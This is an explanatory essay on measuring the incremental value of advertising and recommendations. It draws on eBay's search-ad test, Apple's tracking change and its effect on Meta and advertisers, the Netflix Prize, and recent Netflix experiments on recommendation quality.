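Advertisers should care about an ad's incremental effect, which is the difference between what happens with the ad and what would have happened without it. The best-known test comes from the auction site eBay, which used to buy ads on searches for its own name. Someone who typed "ebay" into a search engine would see a paid link to eBay above a free link to the same site. In the spring of 2012, eBay switched these ads off for several weeks and measured how many visitors it lost. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) found that the ads had no measurable short-term benefit. Most people who would have clicked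 on the paid link evidently clicked on the free one instead. eBay stopped buying the ads, which had cost it more than $50 million a year.

Blake and colleagues also tested ads on searches that didn't include eBay's name. These ads did influence new and infrequent customers. But most of the money went on showing ads to frequent customers, whose purchases the ads didn't affect, and the average return was negative. Few companies are as well known as eBay was, so a less familiar shop might get a better return.

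*Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices* (Rao and Simonov, 2018) summarises later experiments on the search engine Bing, which covered many more companies. When no competitor is advertising, a company's ad on searches for its own name brings about 1.4 extra visits per 100 searches, while a simple count of clicks would suggest 40. If each click costs 10 cents, each extra visitor costs almost $2.90.

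The result is very different when a competitor would take the top place if the company withdrew its ad. A competitor in the top place takes about 18 of every 100 clicks, but only two or three if it appears lower down. By withdrawing, the company would therefore lose about 15 visits per 100 searches. Its ad has a large effect, mostly because it keeps the competitor's ad out of the top place. The search engine earns money from the company for a place it would otherwise sell to the competitor.

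Ads that aim to create new demand are harder to test. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 experiments with large American retailers and financial companies, which spent $2.8 million on the ads. In a typical campaign, the retailer spent 14 cents per person over two weeks. If half the price of each sale is profit before advertising costs, the campaign breaks even when it raises sales by 28 cents per person. A rise of 35 cents would give a 25% return, which is very good for two weeks.

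The trouble is that sales vary enormously from one person to the next. The average person in the typical campaign spent $7, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot. Suppose N people are eligible to see the ad and another N are not. The number of standard errors by which a true effect Δ stands out from zero is, on average,

t = √(N/2) × Δ/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of sales. With a million people in each group and an effect of 35 cents, t is 3.3, which is enough to show that the ad did something. But the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14 to 56 cents, so the retailer still couldn't tell whether it had made or lost money. To separate 35 cents from the break-even 28 cents equally clearly, with a t of 3, the same formula requires about 20 million people in each group.

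Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao report that the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. The advertisers were large, established companies, and a small firm with few other sales might see the effect of an ad more easily.

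Advertisers who don't run an experiment often compare people who saw an ad with people who didn't, which can be much worse than running one. In Lewis and Rao's example, an ad that costs half a cent to show, for a product that earns $30 a sale, pays for itself if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. But sellers show ads to likely buyers. If the people who saw the ad were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than those who didn't, they would include 600 extra buyers for every one the ad persuaded. Lewis and Rao call this very modest targeting, though ten percentage points is a lot. If targeting raised the chance of buying from 2% to 2.2%, there would be 12 extra buyers for every one persuaded, still enough to make the comparison useless.

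They cite a 2008 article in which comScore's president used this kind of comparison and reported a 300% improvement among people who saw the ads. They argue that if that were the true effect, ads should have cost at least ten times as much as they did.

An experiment that can't distinguish a profit from a loss also can't show that the ad had no effect. Some experiments found clear benefits, and *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, by Lewis, Rao and Reiley, discusses evidence that online ads can increase sales in physical shops. Counting clicks misses those sales, so it can understate an ad's effect as well as overstate it.

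### Why prediction pays the seller anyway

Suppose a shop can advertise to 1,000 regular customers or to 1,000 strangers. Of the regulars, 50 will buy something without seeing the ad and 51 will buy if they see it. Of the strangers, 5 will buy without the ad and 8 with it. Advertising to the strangers therefore brings in three extra sales, while advertising to the regulars brings in one. But a model that accurately predicts purchases will rank the regulars higher, because 51 is more than 8. If the shop credits the ad with every purchase that follows it, the regulars will look more than six times as valuable, and the shop will bid more to reach them.

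The model was trained to predict purchases, and it did so correctly. A seller could instead train a model to predict how much an ad changes purchases, but it would need to withhold ads from people at random and then find very small differences in very noisy sales. In the meantime, it can earn a lot from accurate predictions of what people will do that contain little information about whether the ad changes their behavior. High ad revenue is therefore weak evidence that a company can influence people, even when it is good evidence that the company can predict what they will do.

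Very small effects can also be worth paying for. In Lewis and Rao's example, the advertiser breaks even if the ad changes what one person in 6,000 buys. The seller earns $30 from showing the ad to those 6,000 people, and it can repeat this across billions of showings. It gains a moment of attention from nearly everyone else who sees the ad without changing what they buy. Better prediction can help both the advertiser and the seller if it finds the one person in fewer attempts.

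In 2013, newspapers and business magazines widely reported eBay's finding that ads on searches for its own name did little, but few companies in a similar position stopped buying such ads. Rao and Simonov followed companies' bids on Bing and estimated that only 11% of those that, like eBay, faced no regular competition on searches for their own name stopped. They also detected no rise in experiments, although a company can pause an ad for a few weeks without any programming. Of 395 companies with little competition, 72% had at some point changed their advertising sharply enough that they could estimate its effect, but those with small effects were no more likely to cut back later than those with large ones.

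Rao and Simonov suggest that the reason may lie inside the companies that buy the ads. A marketing manager who runs such a test may discover that last year's spending was wasted and then lose part of next year's budget. A finance chief has much more reason to want the result, but usually isn't the person placing the bids.

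## What happened when Apple cut off tracking data

In April 2021, Apple changed the iPhone's software, which cost Meta much of its off-platform data (data on what people do in other companies' apps and websites). Meta had used this data to choose ads and to count the purchases that followed them. It kept its users, brand and sales staff, so the change resembles the test of weakening a firm's prediction while holding everything else fixed.

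### What the prompt took away

Until then, every iPhone gave apps an identifier for advertisers, a code that was the same in every app on the phone. In *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, Aridor, Che and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who sees a Nike ad on Meta, taps it and buys shoes in Nike's app. Nike's app would report the purchase and the phone's identifier to Meta, which could then match the purchase to the person who had seen the ad.

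Under Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy, an app must ask for permission to "track your activity across other companies' apps and websites". If the user taps "Ask App Not to Track", the phone withholds the identifier. Meta then no longer learns that the person compared running shoes in a shop's app, which would have helped it choose an ad. It also doesn't learn whether the person bought the shoes after seeing the ad, so it can't tell the advertiser how many sales followed.

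Losing purchase data hurts targeting as well as measurement, because Meta trains its targeting models on purchases, and a purchase it can't match to an ad looks the same as no purchase. Meta filled the gaps with statistical estimates, which it calls "modeled" conversions.

Meta kept much of its data. It could still see everything people did on Facebook and Instagram, and Apple's policy didn't apply to Android phones. *Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising* (Aridor and Che, 2024) points out that it didn't apply to web browsers either, even on an iPhone. An analyst quoted in eMarketer's *Meta calls out AppTrackingTransparency as anti-competitive* said Meta still had "oodles of first-party data", meaning data from its own services.

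Most people who saw the prompt refused tracking, but estimates vary. Aridor and colleagues cite reports of 80% to 85%, while the earlier paper by Aridor and Che cites an industry figure of up to 66%.

### How good the natural experiment is

Meta didn't choose the change or its timing, which avoids a common problem in studying what companies do. Cecere and Lemaire (2022) also had a comparison group. They used Facebook ads aimed at Android users to estimate what would have happened to ads aimed at iPhone users without the change. iPhones had 46.8% of the American market in September 2021. Apple also required all app developers to show the same prompt before tracking people, whereas under the European Union's privacy law, websites design their own consent screens and some ignore the rules.

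The timing also suggests that Apple's change was responsible. Few people installed the new software until about five weeks after its release, when Apple began urging them to. Aridor and colleagues found that the cost per conversion recorded by Meta jumped by 25% about a week later. A gradual decline in demand for online shopping wouldn't produce a jump like that.

But the recorded cost per customer can rise even if ads work as well as before. If an ad still brings in ten customers and Meta can see only eight of them, the recorded cost of each goes up by 25%. Targeting and measurement got worse at the same time, and most of the difficulty in the later studies comes from separating the two effects.

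The pandemic also makes the main study's results harder to interpret. Mi3, an Australian marketing publication, noted that the study covers a boom in online shopping and the return to normal that followed. Shops that grew quickly through Instagram ads in 2020 might have shrunk the most in 2022 even without Apple's change.

Apple's change didn't hurt all of Meta's rivals equally. *Revenue Attribution on iOS 14 using Conversion Values in F2P Games* (2021) collects what companies told investors that autumn. Snap blamed the change for missing its revenue target, Twitter said the effect was smaller than it had expected, and Alphabet reported a modest effect on YouTube. Apple also sells ads in its App Store, and *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) cites a press report that the change brought this business a windfall. So Meta's losses include money that advertisers moved to sellers whose ads still worked.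 Meta might have kept some of that money if every seller had lost the same data.

### What happened to the advertisers

Aridor, Che, Hollenbeck, Kaiser and McCarthy wrote the most detailed study, which *Management Science* later published. Their working paper used advertising records from 2,220 companies, revenue records from 1,801 online shops, and order records from 222 of the advertisers, which sold through the e-commerce service Shopify.

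The study first compared click-through rates for two kinds of campaign run by the same advertisers. In a conversion-optimised campaign, Meta looks for people likely to buy something on the advertiser's site, so it needs off-platform data. In a click-optimised campaign, it looks for people likely to click, which it can learn from its own records. The study used click-through rates because Meta could still count clicks after Apple's change. After the change, the rate for conversion-optimised ads fell by 0.52 percentage points relative to the rate for click-optimised ads, a 37% drop from the starting rate of 1.4%. The two kinds of campaign had followed similar trends beforehand.

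This is good evidence that targeting itself got worse, but the 37% may overstate how many clicks conversion-optimised campaigns lost. In Aridor and Che's earlier analysis, the click-through rate of conversion-optimised ads fell by only 7.7% after the change. The two calculations use different methods, but the gap between them suggests that click-optimised ads did better over the same period. Meta's click prediction may have improved. Both kinds of campaign also compete in the same auctions, so if conversion-optimised campaigns started bidding for the wrong people, click-optimised campaigns could have picked up some of the right ones.

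Advertisers moved some of their money, though less than one might expect. Meta had 73% of the online advertising budgets in the sample. Relative to the other companies, those that had depended on Meta most moved about 5 percentage points of their spending to Google and no measurable amount to TikTok. UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet* suggests that Google suffered less because it could still track people across its own search engine, YouTube, Gmail and Maps. *Tracking-Based Advertising After Apple's App Tracking Transparency*, a later article on competition policy by Aridor, Hollenbeck and McCarthy, takes the small shift as a sign that advertisers had no good substitute for Meta. It could also mean that the ads had worsened less than the click-through rates imply.

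### Why the revenue estimates run from 8% to 40%

The study's most quoted result is that the half of shops more dependent on Facebook and Instagram lost 37% to 39% of their total revenue relative to the other half. The study split the shops by the share of their revenue that came from Facebook and Instagram visitors in the year before the change, then compared the two halves over the 12 months before it and the 18 months after.

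The 37% and 39% figures differ only because of arithmetic. The regression in the June 2024 working paper gives a coefficient of −0.463 on the logarithm of revenue, which converts to exp(−0.463) − 1, or −37%. Aridor and colleagues give 39% in the text of that version and 37% in a later abstract.

The published version, *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, uses several methods and reports losses between 8% and 40%. The working paper's 37% estimate was already imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13% to 54%, and its estimates differed by shop size. Shops with below-median revenue lost about 68% relative to their less dependent counterparts, while the estimate for larger shops was a 17% gain, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

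When small and large shops differ that much, the average depends heavily on how a method weights them. Suppose ten shops earn $100,000 a month each and lose half of it, while one shop earns $9 million and loses nothing. Their combined revenue falls by 5%. A regression on the logarithm of revenue weights each shop equally, so it would give an estimate of about a 47% fall.

The higher estimates are also hard to reconcile with how little these shops seemed to sell through Meta. According to the working paper, visits from Facebook and Instagram brought in about 1% of the median shop's revenue, and only about one shop in twenty got more than 18% from them. A shop that gets 5% of its revenue from Meta can't directly lose 37% when those sales disappear. The records undercount Meta's contribution because they credit a sale to the last link the customer followed, so Meta gets no credit when someone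 sees an ad on Instagram and finds the shop through Google the next day. A shop also loses the repeat purchases of customers it never gained. Still, these effects would have to be very large to make up the difference, and part of it may come from the end of the pandemic boom.

The Shopify records are more direct evidence for an effect of advertising. The companies in these records that relied more on Meta had 28.5% fewer orders from new customers, relative to the rest, and no clear change in orders from existing ones. We would expect this if ads had become worse at finding new people who might buy.

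All these figures describe advertisers' revenue, and Meta's own revenue could have fallen by much less. They also compare firms with one another rather than measuring total losses. If a customer who would have found a small shop through Instagram bought from a larger rival instead, the revenue gap between the two widened by twice the value of the sale, although total spending didn't change.

### What a new customer costs without the data

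Researchers who can run an experiment on the ads themselves don't need to count recorded purchases or compare one shop with another. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment, run from inside Meta and covering more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. It estimated how many incremental customers each campaign gained, and how many the same campaign would gain if Meta instead targeted people likely to click, which requires no off-platform data.

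The median cost of an incremental customer was $38.16 with off-platform data. The median loss in effectiveness without that data would raise the cost to $49.93, a 31% increase, so each dollar would bring in about 24% fewer new customers. An early draft put the increase at 37%, a figure unrelated to the 37% fall in click-through rates. Wernerfelt and colleagues also found that ads chosen with off-platform data brought in more long-term customers per dollar, and that small advertisers would lose the most without it.

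The large drop in incremental customers in this experiment suggests that off-platform data also help Meta find people whom an ad will persuade, despite the worry that ad targeting mostly finds customers who would have bought anyway. If targeting did only that, removing the purchase data would hardly affect the number of incremental customers.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of Apple's change, as Aridor and colleagues point out. After the change, Meta kept predicting purchases, using the data it still had and estimates of what was missing, rather than switching to predicting clicks.

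Meta also had an interest in the answer, because it was telling governments and the public that Apple's policy hurt small businesses. Becker Friedman Institute's *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (2022) lists two of its four authors, Wernerfelt and Moakler, as Meta employees. Wernerfelt had moved to Northwestern University by the time of publication, while Moakler was still at Meta. The other two, Tuchman and Shapiro, worked at universities throughout. The design is sound, but a randomised experiment of this size would be hard to run without Meta's help, so outsiders can't easily repeat it.

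Deisenroth, Manjeer and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Advertising and Market Structure*, studied Apple's actual change using data on all of Meta's American advertisers. They found that after advertising became less effective, companies spent less on it, markets became more concentrated, and product prices rose. Steven Tadelis, a co-author, also worked on the study that found eBay's search ads nearly useless. The two findings are compatible because eBay was far better known than most advertisers.

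### The European rulings on Apple's prompt

Competition authorities took an interest because Apple wrote the rule, enforced it through its control of the App Store, and competed for ad sales with the companies that had to obey it. Apple's definition of tracking covers data that one company gets from another. Apple can therefore combine data from its App Store, music service and other products without its apps having to show the prompt.

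Apple had a second possible motive. Some app developers who earned less from ads began charging their users, and Apple takes a commission on many payments made inside apps. Sokol and Zhu (2022), in *Harming Competition and Consumers Under the Guise of Protecting Privacy*, argue that the policy would also make it harder for people to leave the iPhone, which would strengthen Apple's position.

France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. It accepted the aim of protecting privacy but objected to the way Apple had pursued it. Apple's prompt didn't satisfy European privacy law on its own, so an app usually had to show a second consent screen. A user could refuse tracking once but had to agree to it twice. According to the University of Hamburg Business School's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs*, the authority used the study by Aridor and colleagues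 to reject Apple's claim that the policy had not harmed advertisers. (One of the study's authors works at the school.)

Italy's authority reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 and fined Apple €98.6 million. It found that developers had to ask for consent twice for the same purpose, and that Apple could have protected privacy equally well with a single request. Apple said it would appeal.

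In February 2025, Germany's Federal Cartel Office told Apple that, in its preliminary view, Apple was treating other developers more strictly than itself. Apple offered to make its own consent screens and those of other developers more similar in wording and design, and to let developers combine their consent requests. In December 2025, the office began asking publishers and advertising companies whether those changes would be enough.

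None of these authorities objected to letting people refuse tracking. More people might agree to tracking if the prompt were fairer, but apps would still have to ask for the identifier, which they used to get unless the phone's owner had found the setting and changed it.

### Meta's fall in 2022

Meta told investors that its revenue would have grown from the second quarter of 2021 to the third without Apple's changes. In February 2022, it estimated that the changes would cost it about $10 billion that year. The next day, its shares lost 26% of their value, or more than $230 billion. *Digital Platforms Implement Privacy Centric Policies* (Kesler, 2022) cites the $10 billion estimate from press coverage.

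The share price is a poor guide to what the data were worth. In the same results, Meta reported that Facebook's daily users had fallen slightly for the first time and forecast weak growth. By early November 2022, its shares were about three-quarters below their September 2021 peak, but investors were also worried about Meta's spending. Its costs rose by 23% in 2022, partly because of its investment in virtual reality, and its operating income fell by 38%.

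Meta's revenue fell from $117.9 billion in 2021 to $116.6 billion in 2022, its first annual decline, after growing 37% the year before. If the estimate that Apple's change reduced 2022 revenue by $10 billion is right, revenue would otherwise have grown by about 7%, to $126.6 billion, so most of the slowdown had other causes. A stronger dollar reduced the value of foreign sales, lowering revenue by about 5%. Pandemic demand was also fading, and people were spending more time on TikTok, a rival short-video app.

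Meta never published the calculation behind the $10 billion. The company had reason to choose a high number, since blaming Apple was easier than telling investors that users were leaving for a competitor. It also made the estimate early in the year it covered. But the estimate is the only official figure, and it isn't implausible given what the experiments found.

### Why revenue recovered

Meta's revenue rose by 16% in 2023, to $134.9 billion, and its share price nearly tripled. Its quarterly revenue has more than doubled since the third quarter of 2022. Apple hadn't reversed its policy, so Meta did this without most of the data it had lost.

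Meta's own explanation was better models. It invested heavily in AI systems that could get more out of its remaining data, and it told investors that advertisers had received over 20% more conversions in the last quarter of 2022 than a year earlier. Meta also showed 23% more ads in that quarter, so conversions per ad hardly changed. Advertisers got a better deal mainly because the average price of an ad had fallen by 22%. Better models may still have helped keep the conversion rate steady, because many of the additional ads ran in places where people are less likely to buy, such as short videos. Part of the reported rise in conversions may also come from Meta's estimates of purchases it could no longer see.

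The additional ad space clearly helped Meta recover. In 2023, Meta showed 28% more ads at an average price 9% lower, which together account for its 16% revenue growth. Some of the new space came from Reels, Meta's short-video format. But time spent on Reels partly replaced time in the main feeds, where Meta earned more per hour, and Meta said Reels had reduced its overall revenue until about the third quarter of 2023. Reels therefore helped the recovery mostly because it stopped reducing revenue.

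Demand from Chinese exporters is the easiest contribution to measure. Companies in China, including the online retailers Temu and Shein, spent $13.7 billion with Meta in 2023, up from $7.4 billion in 2022. That increase equals about a third of Meta's revenue growth for the year. It may overstate what Meta gained from the exporters, because without them other advertisers would have bought many of the same ad slots for less. The gain may also have been larger than the increase, because the exporters' bids raised the prices that other auction winners paid.

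These explanations overlap. Temu could spend so much partly because Meta's models could find buyers for thousands of cheap products, and better recommendations kept people watching the videos in which the ads appeared. The published figures are not detailed enough to separate these effects, but they do show that prediction can't explain all of the growth. At least a third of it came from new customers in one country, and the average price of an ad fell.

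### How much of the revenue depended on the data

By Meta's estimate, the change cost it $10 billion of the $126.6 billion it would otherwise have earned, so L, the share of revenue that depended on the lost data, was about 8%. But Apple cut off the data for only some users. In the United States, iPhones were about 47% of phones, and 80% to 85% of their owners refused tracking, so the change affected a little under 40% of all phone users. If those people brought in 40% of Meta's revenue, Meta lost about 20% of what it would have earned from them.

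This is close to the experiment's result, where each dollar of advertising brought in 24% fewer new customers without the data. If advertisers paid no more per new customer than before, Meta's revenue from the affected ads would also fall by 24%. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because both numbers come from Meta or its data. The 40% is also a guess, because iPhone owners tend to be worth more to advertisers and people also use Facebook on computers.

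A reasonable estimate is that off-platform data accounted for a fifth to a quarter of what Meta earned from each affected user, at least before Meta had time to adapt. If every user's data had disappeared at once, the loss might have been more than 8%, up to about a fifth or a quarter. It might have been below that range if Google and the others had lost their data too.

Apple's change tested the value of only one input to Meta's predictions. Meta could keep making them because it still had years of records of what each person had liked, watched and clicked on in its own apps, along with the models and computers to use those records. The three-quarters or more of revenue that survived therefore includes whatever those records and models were worth, as well as the value of having billions of users to show ads to.

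## What better recommendations are worth: the Netflix Prize and after

Apple's change took data away from Meta's models but left the models in place. Most of the public evidence on what a better model is worth, when the customers and the catalogue stay the same, comes from Netflix. The company ran a contest to improve its predictions, and its researchers have since estimated how much less people would watch if it went back to older methods.

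### The contest

In 2006 Netflix mainly rented out DVDs by post, and it asked its customers to rate films from one to five stars. That October it offered $1 million for the best method of predicting those ratings, provided it was at least 10% more accurate than Netflix's own system, Cinematch. Sill, who tells the story in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (2010), was on a team that tied for first place but lost because it submitted its entry 20 minutes after the winner.

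Contestants received more than 100 million ratings from 480,189 anonymous customers, covering 17,770 films and television series. They had to predict another 2.8 million that Netflix withheld. A public leaderboard showed each team's accuracy on part of these, the quiz set. Netflix used the rest, the test set, to pick the winner, so a team couldn't win by adjusting its model to fit the published scores.

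The measure of accuracy was root-mean-square error, or RMSE. If r̂ᵢ is the predicted rating, rᵢ the true one and n the number of ratings, then

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ(r̂ᵢ − rᵢ)²].

Suppose a system predicts 3.5, 4.5 and 3 stars for three films, and the customer gives them 4, 4 and 5. The errors are 0.5, 0.5 and 2, their squares average 1.5, and the RMSE is the square root of that, 1.22. A system that missed every rating by one star would get a better RMSE of 1.00, even though the average miss is one star in both cases, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

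The simplest sensible method is to predict that everyone will give a film its average rating. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) reports an error of 1.0540 for this method on the quiz set, compared with 0.9514 for Cinematch. Netflix's work on Cinematch had therefore reduced the error by about a tenth of a star. The contest required a further 10% improvement, to 0.8563, which was almost as large a reduction.

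### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation did more than any other technique to lower the error. It treats the ratings as a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film. The contestants had ratings for only 1.2% of the table's roughly 8.5 billion cells. The method fills in the rest by giving every customer and every film a short list of numbers, called factors. To predict a rating, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, as a feed's retrieval stage does.

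Training starts with arbitrary numbers and corrects them one known rating at a time. Suppose a customer's list is (1.0, 0.5) and a film's is (3.0, 1.0). The prediction is 3.0 + 0.5 = 3.5 stars. If the customer actually gave the film 5, the error is 1.5, and the software moves each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it:

new customer factor = old customer factor + 0.01 × error × film factor,

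with the same rule, the other way round, for the film. The customer's list becomes (1.045, 0.515), the film's becomes (3.015, 1.0075), and the prediction rises to 3.67. After many passes through the 100 million ratings, customers with similar tastes end up with similar lists. With 100 factors each, about 50 million numbers stand in for the whole table.

Nobody decides in advance what the factors mean. Sill found that some were easy to recognise when a model had only a few. One had teen comedies such as *American Pie* at one end and *Citizen Kane* at the other, and another separated romantic comedies from *Star Trek*. The factors became harder to interpret as their number grew. The method spread quickly among contestants because a programmer using the name Simon Funk, who had suddenly appeared in fourth place, described it in detail on his website.

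### What Netflix used, and what it left unused

Netflix also paid $50,000 a year for the best progress, on condition that the winners explain their method. A team from AT&T's research laboratory won in 2007 with an 8.43% improvement, after more than 2,000 hours of work on a blend of 107 algorithms. Amatriain, who worked at Netflix, writes in *Big & Personal* that its engineers took the two algorithms in the blend that performed best on their own, matrix factorisation and a type of neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. They had to rework both to handle more than 5 billion ratings and to adjust as members rated more films. Both were still part of the recommendation system in 2013.

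| Method | RMSE | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | – |
| Matrix factorisation alone | 0.8914 | 6.3% |
| Matrix factorisation and the neural network | 0.88 | 7.5% |
| The 107 algorithms of 2007 | 0.871 | 8.4% |
| The winning blend of 2009 | 0.8554 | 10.1% |

Two of the 107 algorithms produced almost nine-tenths of the 2007 improvement. Progress also slowed over time. The teams gained more than 8.5% in the first 18 months and needed well over another year for the remaining point and a half. By early 2009, one leading team was offering new members about $7,000 of the prize money for each 0.0001 reduction in its error.

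Netflix never put the final blend of several hundred models into service. Amatriain and his colleague Justin Basilico explained on the company's blog, as quoted in The Next Web's *Remember Netflix’s $1m algorithm contest?* (2012), that Netflix had tested some of the new methods and the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Sill wrote in 2010 that many of the winning techniques had gone into Cinematch and that customers had become more loyal as a result, though he gave no figure for the loyalty. The two accounts are consistent if he was counting techniques from the earlier rounds.

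The business had also moved from DVDs to streaming. DVD customers chose carefully because a disc took days to arrive and more than a day to exchange, and Netflix learned nothing about their viewing except perhaps a star rating. Streaming customers want a programme now and can try several before settling on one, and Netflix can see which ones they abandon. Accurate star ratings were worth less once Netflix had records of what people watched.

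Part of the remaining error was probably impossible to remove. People rate the same film differently on different days, and Amatriain notes that the limit this puts on accuracy was fairly close to the prize target. That makes the 10% improvement more impressive than it looks. If, for illustration, this inconsistency alone produced an error of 0.80, the rest of the error can be calculated, because the squares of independent errors add up. The avoidable part of Cinematch's error would be √(0.9514² − 0.80²), or 0.51, and at the prize target it would be √(0.8563² − 0.80²), or 0.31. Cutting the total error by 10% would then mean cutting the avoidable part by about 40%. Even so, the estimates customers saw were typically closer by less than a tenth of a star.

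A system that predicts ratings well may also still recommend poorly, because people give high ratings to films they admire but don't want to watch on an ordinary evening. Amatriain describes popularity as the obvious starting point for choosing what to show, because the average member is most likely to watch what most others are watching. Netflix once tested two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*. The list that leaned towards popular programmes did better than the one that looked more relevant to most people and included the original British series.

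### The claim of a billion dollars a year

The best-known figure for the value of these systems comes from *The Netflix Recommender System*, by Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015). Both worked at Netflix, and they thought personalisation and recommendations together saved the company more than $1 billion a year.

They argue that good recommendations are valuable because they reduce cancellations. Netflix's revenue then came entirely from monthly fees. A typical member lost interest after looking for something to watch for 60 to 90 seconds and seeing 10 to 20 titles, and a member who keeps finding nothing may leave. Over the years in which Netflix developed its recommendations, the share of members who cancelled each month fell by several percentage points, to the low single digits. Lower cancellation meant that Netflix needed fewer new members to replace those who left.

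Gomez-Uribe and Hunt published no calculation, but a rough one shows that the claim is possible. If recommendations cut the monthly cancellation rate by one percentage point, Netflix, with 65 million members, kept 650,000 more of them each month, or 7.8 million over a year. At about $100 a year each, those members would be worth $780 million, and a cut of two percentage points would be worth over $1.5 billion. Crediting the recommendations with the fall in cancellations is doubtful, because over the same years Netflix moved from DVDs to streaming and began to commission its own series, and either change could have persuaded people to stay.

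An experiment could settle the question, but small effects on cancellations are hard to detect. If half the members in a test keep their subscriptions, Netflix needs about 2 million people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points. Netflix found several clear improvements in retention every year. More often, a new algorithm got people to watch more without measurably affecting cancellations, or only moved viewing from one part of the service to another.

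Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also reported that recommendations influenced the choice of about 80% of hours watched, and that search accounted for the rest. Netflix's researchers were still using that figure in 2026. It has the same weakness as a count of clicks on an ad for a shop's own name, because a member who started a series from the home page might have searched for it if it hadn't been shown there. The incremental effect of the recommendations could therefore be far below 80%.

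### What today's system adds to older ones

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated that effect. They used the viewing records of about 2 million American members over 35 days in early 2025, when the catalogue held roughly 7,000 titles. In their model, the appeal of title j to a member is

uⱼ = a·bⱼ + βⱼRⱼ,

where a is a list of numbers for the member's tastes, calculated from what she has watched, and bⱼ is a list for the title. Their product is matrix factorisation again. Rⱼ is 1 if Netflix recommends the title and 0 if not, and βⱼ is the boost that a recommendation gives. The chance that she watches title j that day is

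P(j) = exp(uⱼ) / [1 + Σₖ exp(uₖ)],

where the 1 stands for the option of watching nothing.

Separating a·bⱼ from βⱼ is difficult because Netflix recommends titles to the people most likely to want them. But it also varies its recommendations a little at random to learn about tastes, so similar members sometimes see different titles. Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against a five-week experiment with about a million members in each of eight groups. Each group saw more of one kind of title, such as films or unscripted shows, and less of everything else. The model's predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

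They then simulated what members would do if Netflix used simpler methods to choose recommendations. Engagement here means the chance that a member plays something on a given day.

| How Netflix chooses what to recommend | Engagement (today's system = 100) | Gain on the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 84 | – |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | 88 | 4 |
| Matrix factorisation | 96 | 8 |
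| Today's system | 100 | 4 |

Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%, far less than 80%. People would still search and finish series they had started, because the simulation did not change the "continue watching" row. Matrix factorisation, which contestants were using in 2006, provides three-quarters of the gain over random choice. The biggest improvement comes from replacing one list for everybody with a fairly simple personal list.

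The estimated 4% loss from replacing today's system with matrix factorisation could be too high or too low. Zielnicki and colleagues used a basic, untuned version, and Netflix's 2015 system was probably better, so the real progress since then is probably smaller than the estimate. But the simulation also assumes that members would trust poor recommendations as much as they trust today's. They probably wouldn't, and the loss would grow as they stopped looking at the recommendations.

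Members who see a title recommended watch it much more than an average member who doesn't. Zielnicki and colleagues attribute 51.3% of the difference to selection, meaning that Netflix recommends the title to people who were already more likely to watch it. They attribute another 6.8% to mere exposure, the increase in viewing that a recommendation causes for an average member. The remaining 41.9% is targeting, the additional increase for the members Netflix picks.

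Suppose, roughly in line with those shares, that out of 1,000 average members, one watches a certain title without a recommendation and three watch it with one. Out of 1,000 members whom Netflix picks, 16 would watch it anyway and 30 watch it with a recommendation. The recommendation adds 14 viewers instead of two, so choosing the right people matters much more than taking up space on the screen. But about half of those 30 would have watched without the recommendation.

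The size of the targeting share depends partly on the model's assumption that recommending a given title adds the same amount to its appeal for every member. The formula turns these equal additions into unequal changes in the chance of watching. With only one title on offer, raising its appeal from −3 to −2 lifts the chance from 5% to 12%, while raising it from −1 to 0 lifts it from 27% to 50%. People who are nearly persuaded may well respond most in reality too, but the model doesn't measure each person's response separately.

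*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes a direct experiment with podcasts on Spotify. Recommendations based on a user's music history led to 28.9% more podcast streams than recommendations of whatever was popular in the user's demographic group. On Netflix, the equivalent advantage over a popularity list is about 14%. The gap is unsurprising because the Spotify figure covers only podcasts, which the experiment was promoting, while the Netflix figure covers all viewing.

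### Two months of improvements

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) measured recent progress with an experiment rather than a simulation. For 60 days between February and April 2025, Netflix froze the recommendation system for some subscribers and gave others every update as its engineers released it. The experiment covered 8,559,252 subscribers. The updates were routine, such as changes to a model's structure or to the weight it gave to a finished programme.

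Members who got the updates watched for 0.37% more hours and played something on 0.21% more days. The extra viewing comes to about 27 seconds a day for someone who watches two hours a day. Applied to the 97 billion hours that Netflix members watched in the first half of 2026, the same increase would be about 360 million hours.

Members also finished more programmes, though the average programme they started suited them about as well as before, or perhaps slightly less. The extra viewing went mostly to moderately popular titles. Recommendations and plays shifted from the most popular 5% of titles to the next 45%, and the least popular half hardly gained. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the hits had already reached the people who would like them, while the obscure titles had too few viewers for a model to predict who might like them.

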